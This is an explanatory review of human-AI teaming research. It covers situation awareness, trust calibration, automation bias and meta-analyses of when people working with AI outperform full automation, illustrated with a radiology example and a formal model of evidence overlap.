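# Situation awareness and trust calibration in human-automation teams: when people and AI together outperform full automation

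## What do situation awareness, calibrated trust and complementarity mean?

Human-automation teaming is the study of people who share a task with a machine, such as pilots with an autopilot or plant operators with a controller. Much of its vocabulary comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering concerned with how people use equipment, and is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). These terms still apply because AI is a kind of automation, one that Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, describes as directed at "highly perceptual and cognitive tasks". Researchers want to know whether a person and a machine together do a job better than either would alone.

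When a radiologist reads screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, software can display a suggested BI-RADS category next to each image. This is the standard grade for how suspicious a breast looks. The radiologist can accept the grade, look again or ignore it before deciding whether to call the patient back for further tests. Dratsch and colleagues tested this arrangement in an experiment. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested grades, 12 of which the experimenters had made wrong. If a radiologist finds nothing on a scan and the software shows category 4, "suspicious", one of the two is wrong, and she doesn't know which.

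### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The usual definition, which Endsley (1994) sets out in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, has three levels. Perception means noticing the elements that matter, such as other aircraft, mountains and warning lights for a pilot. Comprehension means understanding what those elements together mean for the goal at hand, as when a commander infers the aim of three enemy aircraft from their position. Projection means predicting what will happen next, at least in the near term. Endsley points out that a novice may notice everything an expert notices and still be unable to put it together. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that reviews in many fields still treat this model as the foundation.

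For the radiologist, perception is seeing a cluster of tiny white specks in the left breast. Comprehension is recognising that specks of this shape, absent from last year's scan, can be an early sign of cancer. Projection is judging what the cluster is likely to become by the next screening round if nobody acts. The concept fits radiology imperfectly because Endsley developed it for dynamic work, where the situation changes while the person is still deciding, and a mammogram does not change. The disease does change, and so does the queue of unread scans in a busy clinic.

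Situation awareness is separate from the decision that follows it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing everyone aboard. On Endsley's reading of the accident reports, the error was mistaking the airliner for an attacker, not the crew's rule for hostile aircraft (warn them off, then shoot if they ignore the warning).

Some researchers have doubted that situation awareness is anything more than good performance under another name. Pew, in the same volume as Endsley's chapter, reports that objection and takes a middle position. He thinks nobody can define awareness without saying what a particular situation demands, but that some of the skill in acquiring it may be general. Researchers can at least measure awareness separately from performance by stopping a simulation, asking the person what is happening, and comparing the answers with what is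 actually happening.

Situation awareness also covers the machine. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI*, apply the three levels to the AI, so that the user should know what it did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a similar case. Our radiologist would need to know that the software gave a 4 and which region it marked. She would also need some idea of whether it reacted to the specks or to an old surgical scar, and whether it would have given the same grade to a scan from a different X-ray machine. Researchers differ somewhat on what belongs at each level. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, put knowledge of an AI's strengths and limits under perception, whereas Sanneman and Shah put predicting its behaviour in a similar case under projection.

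Awareness of the AI is only a part of awareness overall. A radiologist could understand the software perfectly and not have looked properly at the breast, and people who mostly watch a machine work do tend to lose their grip on the task itself. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes awareness of oneself as well: a radiologist at the end of a long shift should know that her own reading is worth less than usual. (In AI safety research the same phrase means something else, an AI system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is under test; *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses it in that sense.)

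### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output, such as following it, checking it or overriding it. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A radiologist may trust the software but not consult it because opening it takes too long, or distrust it but follow it because hospital policy obliges her to recall every patient it flags. A researcher therefore cannot simply infer her trust from her behaviour alone.

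Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. Without changing their opinion of the software, our radiologist might order an extra test based on its grade but refuse to cancel one, since a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall.

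Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. If the software grades nine scans in ten correctly, a radiologist who treats it as infallible overtrusts it, and one who treats it as no better than a coin toss distrusts it. Trust also varies in finer ways, such as how sharply the radiologist distinguishes the scans the software handles well from those it handles badly.

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older work uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same things. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

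Miscalibrated trust shows up over many cases, so a single instance of overreliance doesn't show that a person trusted the software too much. Suppose a radiologist has exactly the right amount of trust in software that is right nine times in ten, and has no useful clue of her own about a particular scan. She does well to follow the software's grade. One time in ten that grade will be wrong, and a researcher who knows the diagnosis will score her decision as overreliance, though it is hard to say what she should have done differently.

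Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, separates two errors that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. For example, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist misses a tumour that she would have found by searching. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, the software shows a 4, and she recalls the patient although earlier scans show the same harmless spot unchanged for ten years. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, uses the same two terms. Overreliance means that somebody followed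 a wrong output, and automation bias is one explanation of why. Complacency, a related term, means monitoring a machine too little. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model for both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

### Stages and degree of automation

So far the machine has only given advice. Lee and See's definition of automation is wider: technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Those four activities line up with the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) use in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

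- **Acquiring information.** Software moves the most worrying scans to the top of the queue, or highlights a region for the radiologist to look at.
- **Analysing it.** Software estimates the probability that the region is cancer.
- **Choosing an action.** Software recommends that the clinic recall the patient.
- **Carrying it out.** Software books the appointment and sends the letter.

Real systems don't always fit into one stage. Assigning a BI-RADS category seems to be analysis, but each category comes with standard advice on what to do next, so software that displays one also partly chooses the action. The stages are easier to separate in other clinical work. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies the scheme to the check that hospital staff make on a patient's medicines at admission. Gathering the list of medicines is acquisition, spotting discrepancies is analysis,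 and deciding what to do about them is choice. Updating the record would be carrying out the action.

The machine can also do more or less within a stage. In choosing an action, software might offer the radiologist several options, pick one that goes ahead unless she vetoes it, or decide without her. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages and as it does more within a stage. Systems can often be ranked by this degree, but it can't be measured as a quantity, and some systems can't be ranked at all. For example, nobody can say whether software that analyses scans entirely by itself but never suggests an action is more or less automated than software that does little analysis but offers a menu of actions.

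Under full automation, the software reads the scan, decides and sends the letter, and no person reviews or changes individual results. Someone may still monitor the yearly error rate.

### Three benchmarks

To judge whether the radiologist and the software make a good team, a researcher needs to measure how the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together perform on comparable cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from complementarity, where it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. They call complementarity "synergy", and Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call it "complementary performance".

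The accuracies in this table are invented. Each is the share of scans on which the decision to recall or not was correct.

| Clinic | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation? | Better than full automation? | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 86% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 80% | 90% | 93% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 90% | 80% | 86% | No | Yes | No |

In Clinic A, a study that compared only the radiologist with and without the software would find a real gain of six points, but the clinic would have made fewer mistakes by letting the software decide alone. In Clinic C, the team beats full automation, but the radiologist would have done better alone. A team can achieve augmentation without complementarity only when the machine outperforms the person. If the person is at least as good as the machine, any team that beats the person also beats the machine.

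The gap between Clinics A and B can come entirely from reliance. Suppose the two clinics use the same software and their radiologists have the same unaided skill. In each clinic, the radiologist reads 100 scans and writes down a first answer before seeing the AI's. The radiologist and the AI are both right on 74 scans and both wrong on 4. Only the AI is right on 16, and only the radiologist is right on 6. In Clinic A, the radiologist switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the 16 and keeps her own on 2 of the 6, which gives 74 + 10 + 2 = 86 correct. The other ten cases are six of underreliance and four of overreliance. In Clinic B, the radiologist switches on 15 of the 16 and keeps her own answer on 4 of the 6, which gives 74 + 15 + 4 = 93 correct.

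Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, put the definition formally. Let *L* be the error that each party makes over a set of cases with known answers. The team achieves complementarity on that set when

$$L_{team} < \min(L_{person}, L_{machine})$$

Error can be measured in ways other than the share of wrong answers. For example, a clinic could count a missed cancer as fifty times worse than a needless recall, which might change the ranking of person, machine and team. The team can also reach an answer that neither the person nor the machine gave at first, unlike in the worked example. On a scale of several grades, a radiologist who began at 2 and saw the software's 4 might look again and settle on 3.

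The criterion is relative, and Ferrario and colleagues are wary of treating it as a gold standard. Two poor performers meet it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. It ignores the size of the gain and the resources required, so a gain of a tenth of a point that doubles the reading time counts the same as a large gain that adds little time. A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. And because the calculation requires the right answers, a clinic can use it to assess how the team performed last year but not to decide whether to believe the software about the scan now on the screen.

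Testing whether teams outperform full automation requires measuring how the AI performs alone, which many studies don't do. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear, collected 1,955 effect sizes comparing people who had AI help with people who had none. Only 171 of them came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The other 1,784 can show whether AI help improved people's performance (augmentation), but not whether the team did better than the AI alone.

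## How often do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

People working with an AI usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Three researchers have found this twice, first mostly with older kinds of AI and then with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Results varied widely, and in many experiments the team did better than either the person or the AI alone.

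### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found by searching three databases. Papers qualified only if they reported how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough detail to work out how much participants varied. Requiring results for each alone excludes any task that one can't do at all without the other. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tried several versions of the AI's advice or measured performance in several ways.

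To compare results on different scales, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{team} - \bar{x}_{baseline}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of performance, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. The baseline is the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average in that experiment. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of -0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

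On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of -0.23 (95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). They did better than people alone, with an effect size of +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Compared with the AI alone, the average effect was +0.30, but the interval was -0.03 to 0.62, so it is unclear from these experiments whether the average team beats full automation. Among 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat the better of the two in 140 (44%) and the AI alone in 165 (52%).

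The main average stays between -0.28 and -0.19 when any single paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results on this comparison. They did find such signs for the gain over people alone, so the estimate of +0.64 may be too high. They estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation among results on the main comparison. The rest reflects real differences between experiments, so the average of -0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team.

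### Who was stronger to begin with

The team's results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. This table gives the team's average *g* against each of the three baselines.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against the better of the two | Against the person alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | -0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 |
| AI stronger | 249 | -0.54 | +0.74 | -0.53 |
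| Person stronger | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Deciding | 336 | -0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Creating | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 | +1.07 |

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which the meta-analysis includes, illustrates the pattern. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Participants from the same pool then classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

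A rough calculation suggests that the team did worse than the AI on the reviews because it settled too few disagreements correctly. It assumes that each task has two possible answers, that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that the team keeps any answer on which both agree. In 100 reviews, both would be right on 40, both wrong on 12, only the AI right on 33, and only the person right on 15. To reach 69, the team must have settled 29 of the 48 disagreements correctly, whereas always siding with the AI would have settled 33 correctly. In 100 bird pictures, there would be 36 disagreements, with the person right on 22 and the AI on 14. To reach 90, the team must have settled 31 of them correctly, far more than by always siding with either one.

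Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. This is a plausible hypothesis, since somebody who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for spotting the AI's mistakes. But part of the pattern comes from how the comparison is defined. Any useful help from the AI counts as complementarity when the person is stronger, whereas the team has to beat the AI when the AI is stronger, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The AI helped people more with the reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points).

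Decision tasks involved choosing among options or giving a number, while creation tasks called for an open-ended response such as a summary. The average gain for creation tasks is uncertain, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.48, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams gain more on creation tasks because creative work combines human insight with routine filling-in that AI does well. But the teams beat the AI by much more than they beat the people, so another explanation is that people were better than the AI at these tasks. If so, the advantage may not last as writing models improve.

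The AI in this meta-analysis is old. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and many of the systems were simple statistical models or image classifiers. For 65 of the effect sizes, the experimenters simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system. The yearly average effect rose from -0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, but this is weak evidence that teamwork got better. Teams' lead over people alone changed little up to 2022 and rose only modestly in 2023, while their results against the AI alone improved a lot, which suggests that the later experiments happened to use AI that was weaker relative to the people.

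### Results with language models

*AutoAnalysis*, the self-updating meta-analysis, covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments. In the October 2026 run, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average effect of -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18) for teams compared with the better of the two, based on the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. The average compared with people alone was +0.53. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20, so the results are not good evidence that teams have got worse since 2024. As before, AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were. People and AI working alone now performed about equally well on creation tasks.

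AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, which could introduce errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a second agent, built on another developer's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish. Most of the AI models it covers have therefore probably been superseded, and stronger models are harder for a team to outperform.

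Two narrower meta-analyses are consistent with this pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found augmentation, with small but consistent gains in creative output when people worked with generative AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone in studies that tested both.

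In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beat GPT-4o alone. The study analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

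Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that people were doing more than copying answers. Conversation may well matter, since a person can question a bad answer and get a better one. But part of the gain could also come from giving the model more attempts, which software could do without a person. Both models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a person can add very little to an AI that gets nearly every question right.

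### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because of how the experiments were run. They checked whether participants in each of the 74 studies could learn how good the AI was. In the typical study, a participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none gave it to some participants while withholding it from others. In all 370 comparisons, participants had a single task in an artificial setting, so the meta-analysis has little bearing on people who supervise a machine while busy with something else.

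Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without feedback, and repeated the comparison using only the studies in which the AI explained its answers. The table shows the team's *g* against the better of the two, with 95% credible intervals. Given the statistical model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the interval.

| Studies | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% credible interval |
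|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | -0.17 | -0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | -0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | -0.31 | -0.48 to -0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | -0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the loss for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Among studies with explanations, feedback had an estimated advantage of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right and so learn which explanations to believe.

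The result is correlational because each research team decided whether to give feedback. The teams also chose their own tasks, participants and AI, any of which could have produced the difference. Berger and colleagues added the factors from the 2024 meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effect held in all 12 versions. This is some reassurance, but factors that nobody recorded could still explain the effect. The +0.30 is also weakly supported, because only four of the ten feedback studies used explanations.

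One of those four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whose data Riedl and Weidmann have also reanalysed. Participants saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On average, the teams beat both people alone and the AI alone. Yet on every question that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The teams captured only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always picking whichever party was right. Anyone who follows advice at all will do somewhat worse when the advice is wrong, but these participants don't appear to have learned to catch the AI's mistakes. On the logic questions, the teams' advantage also did not generalise beyond the particular questions in the experiment.

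In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Learning to follow a better AI brings a team closer to the AI's level, but not above it. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, an October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the earlier verdict as "overly pessimistic". The evidence so far supports a weaker conclusion, that feedback is worth testing in an experiment that assigns it at random.

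### Could participants have found the right answer?

Berger and colleagues also draw on a more basic criticism by Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024). *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* argues that researchers can't call a decision bad unless the participant had enough information to identify a good one. The paper's test is whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response using only what the experimenters provided. That response may still turn out to be wrong, as when a radiologist sensibly follows reliable software on a scan it misreads.

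In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and they see a confidence score for each prediction. The experimenters don't tell them how common delays are, or if the score takes into account whether the AI predicted a delay. Even a rational participant therefore can't calculate the chance that a given flight will be late. If participants follow the AI when it is wrong, the experimenters may report overreliance, even though participants lacked the information to do better.

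Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. It was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 judged answers by the same rule they used to reward participants. Participants in the others might reasonably have aimed at something different from what the researchers measured.

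This seriously weakens claims that people are irrational or biased in how they use AI, but it does much less to weaken the finding that teams score below the better of the person and the AI. Hullman and colleagues say that a well-designed randomised experiment can still show that one condition outperformed another, even if participants lacked information. The -0.23 is that kind of comparison. If the team got 69% of the reviews right and the AI got 73%, the team did worse, regardless of who was at fault.

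Participants in many of these experiments didn't know how often the AI was wrong on each type of case, and they may have done better if they had. But few professionals know this about the AI they use at work either. Even perfect information about the AI can't help a team beat it unless the person has useful evidence of their own, which is one of the formal conditions for complementarity. The criticism is therefore a reason to run better experiments, but it doesn't justify revising the average upwards.

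### A framework for designing better teams

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, start from the same mixed evidence and ask how to build teams that achieve complementarity. They draw on research into collective intelligence, which studies why some groups perform better than others, and divide a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention. For reasoning, the AI might check a plan for inconsistencies while people settle conflicts between values. For memory, it might retrieve past decisions and track who knows what, while people check that the information is accurate and current. For attention, it might scan constantly for anomalies and pass the ambiguous ones to people. They add a fourth element, governance, which covers who has the authority to decide and when a case must go to someone else.

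This is broader than most of the experiments above, in which one person receives one piece of advice about one case. It gives designers a way to describe failures that an accuracy score would not show, such as an alert that nobody acknowledges or a team in which each person thinks somebody else is checking the AI. The practical advice is to set explicit goals and limits, divide roles, agree on when to question the AI, keep shared records, and train and evaluate the team continuously. In loan approval, for example, the AI would score the applications and human officers would decide the borderline ones.

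The framework does not test any of this, and Gonzalez and colleagues state that no data underlie the work. Some of its claims also go further than the evidence cited for them. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis for the idea that teams gain most in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different mistakes, and they name classification, prediction and diagnosis as the most promising uses. But that meta-analysis did not measure whether the mistakes differed, and it found losses on average in decision tasks, which include most classification and diagnosis. To test the framework, researchers would have to compare teams that follow its advice with teams that don't, and both with the AI alone.

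## What must be true for a team to beat both of its members?

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes, since combining identical answers gains nothing. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces these differences to two sources. One is information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient but the software has only the scan. The other is ability. People and AI process the same information differently, so they find different cases hard.

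### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate experiment. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI based its estimates on each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants saw only these facts, while others also saw a photograph of the house. Everyone made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final figure.

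| Average error, in US dollars | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photographs | 251,282 | 163,080 | 160,095 |
| With photographs | 200,510 | 163,080 | 148,009 |

Only the teams whose human members saw photographs of the houses beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. Even with the photographs, people alone did much worse than the AI, so they helped by adding information it lacked rather than by being better at valuing houses. But the AI lacked that information only because the researchers withheld the photographs from it. Many current models can read images, and this kind of advantage disappears once the AI is given the missing information.

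In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted pictures of animals and objects, each person working with one of two AIs. Alone, each AI got 4 of the 15 wrong (26.7%), and people got about 30% wrong. The first AI had ordinary training. The researchers trained the second partly on people's answers, so that it would do well on pictures people find hard. Teams with the first AI got 24.7% wrong and teams with the second got 14.6% wrong, both significantly better than the AI alone.

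Hemmer and colleagues picked 15 pictures on which the two AIs were equally accurate, so their result shows only that different mistakes help when accuracy is equal. On the full set of test pictures, the second AI got 33.8% wrong and the first 26.7%, so the second may not be the better one to use. A designer who wants an AI that makes different mistakes may have to give up some accuracy.

The person also has to settle enough disagreements with the AI correctly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives conditions for this by counting how often each party corrects the other. When the team always keeps an answer both agree on, it beats the AI only if the person keeps a right answer over the AI's wrong one more often than she rejects a right answer from the AI. The team beats the person only if the AI's advice corrects her mistakes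 more often than it leads her to abandon a right answer.

This is why the invented Clinic A did worse than the AI, while Clinic B beat it. At Clinic A, the radiologist kept 2 right answers of her own but rejected 6 right answers from the AI. At Clinic B, 4 were kept and 1 was rejected. Campagner and colleagues also looked at seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people working with a much stronger AI correct it less, and the team then fails to beat it.

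### How much weaker can one partner be?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found that a weaker partner can still help if its mistakes differ enough from the stronger partner's. They had 145 people sort noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two parties at a time, accounting for each one's confidence and how correlated their judgments were.

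The correlation between a person's judgments and a machine's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A second person therefore tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, while a machine's mistakes are more often different. Adding a machine to a person, or a person to a machine, could help more than adding a second of the same kind, even if the one added is less accurate.

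The two parties still had to be fairly close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair came out ahead only within a narrow range of accuracy differences, and their theory predicts a limit on the difference even if the two parties' judgments are uncorrelated. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) fits this pattern. People and AI were about equally accurate on a set of low-confidence items, and three ways of combining their judgments each did better than either alone.

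Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a harder test than beating a single person and a single machine. In their study, a statistical model combined the pair's judgments after learning from pictures with known answers, an advantage most real teams lack. An earlier paper, *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), also used a statistical method to beat both person and machine, even when the machine was less accurate than the person. These studies show how much useful evidence the person and machine have between them, but a person who has to combine it in her head may get much less out of it.

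### A model of evidence, overlap and trust

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person doing that. The question has two possible answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", which are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of cues, such as the shape of a cluster of specks. Each cue points to the right answer on average but can mislead in a particular case. Each party adds up its cues into a score, positive for one answer and negative for the other.

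**Capability**, written *τ*, is the number of cues a party has multiplied by the strength of each. The party's score follows a bell curve whose mean lies a distance *τ* on the side of the right answer and whose variance is 2*τ*. The party is right whenever its score falls on the correct side of zero, so that

$$\text{accuracy alone} = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\right) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\tau/2}\right)$$

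Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A capability of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing, while 1 gives 76.0% and 2 gives 84.1%.

**Overlap**, written *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the software uses ten features of a scan and the radiologist has already considered five of them, the overlap is 0.5.

The person decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the two scores. With P for the person and A for the AI, the weights are

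$$w_P = \frac{\tau_P - \alpha\lambda\,\tau_A}{\tau_P - \alpha^2\lambda^2\,\tau_A} \qquad w_A = \beta \cdot \frac{\tau_P\,(1 - \alpha\lambda)}{\tau_P - \alpha^2\lambda^2\,\tau_A}$$

**Awareness of overlap**, *α*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the person allows fully for the evidence she shares with the AI. At 0, she treats everything from the AI as new, which economists call correlation neglect, and the weights reduce to 1 for her own score and *β* for the AI's. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. If both relied on the same misleading feature, their agreement is very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

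**Trust**, *β*, multiplies the weight that the AI's score would otherwise get. When *β* is 1, she gives the score the full weight that her own beliefs call for, and when it is 0.5, she gives it half. Kong and colleagues infer *β* from people's decisions, so in Lee and See's terms it is closer to reliance than to an attitude.

The team's accuracy follows from the mean and variance of the weighted sum:

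$$\text{team accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{w_P\tau_P + w_A\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\left(w_P^2\tau_P + w_A^2\tau_A + 2w_Pw_A\lambda\tau_A\right)}}\right)$$

The last term under the root is the penalty for overlap between the cues the person and the AI use. When a shared cue is misleading, it pushes both scores in the same wrong direction, so adding the scores counts the error twice.

### When is the team best?

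An ideal reasoner, with awareness and trust both at 1, does at least as well with the AI's score as she or the AI would alone. She picks the best possible weights for the two scores, and she could match either party by giving the other's score a weight of zero. She does strictly better than either would alone unless one party's evidence contains all of the other's.

So if a real team does worse than one of its members, the loss in this model comes from how the person combined the evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about people who do worse with AI than without it. But the ideal reasoner knows how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with hers, and real people often can't find this out. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines how uncertainty about such quantities could make gains harder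 to achieve. "Behaviour" in this model therefore includes reasonable guesses that turn out wrong, much as Hullman and colleagues argued about experiments.

In the examples below, the person has a capability of 1 and no awareness of overlap. With a trust weight of 1, an overlap of 0.5 and an AI capability of 1.2, the formula gives

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1 + 1.2}{\sqrt{2(1 + 1.2 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 1.2)}}\right) = \Phi(0.844) = 80.1\%$$

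| Overlap | AI capability | Person alone | AI alone | Team, trust 1 | Team, trust 0.5 | Ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 76.0% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 76.0% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 75.9% | 76.1% |

In the first row the team does best, and ignoring the overlap makes almost no difference. In the second, full automation does best. Half of the AI's evidence has a capability of 0.95, so the AI already has 95% of what the person knows. An ideal reasoner would give her own score about a tenth of the weight she gives the AI's, and still gain only a few hundredths of a point over the AI. A person who weights both scores equally mostly adds noise.

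In the third row, the person does best alone because nine-tenths of what the AI offers is evidence she already has, and she counts it twice. With a trust weight of 1, though, the team never scores more than about 1.4 points below the person under the formula, whatever the overlap and capabilities. Double counting does serious harm only if she also gives a weak AI too much weight.

The boundaries between these outcomes come from setting the team's accuracy equal to the person's and then to the AI's. With no awareness of overlap and a trust weight of 1, the team is best when

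$$(2\lambda - 1)\,\tau_P < \tau_A < \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 8\lambda}}{4\lambda}\,\tau_P$$

Below this range the person does best alone, and above it the AI does. At an overlap of 0.5, the team beats both members with any AI whose capability is below 1.62 (81.6% accuracy). At an overlap of 0.9, the AI has to be between 73.6% and 76.8% accurate. The range vanishes when the overlap reaches 1.

Lower trust moves both limits down. It protects the person from a weak AI that mostly repeats her own evidence, but it also lets a strong AI overtake the team sooner. In the table, half trust helps in the third row and hurts in the second. So the best trust weight for someone who ignores overlap is not always 1. Kong and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's advice below the range, showing it within the range and automating above it.

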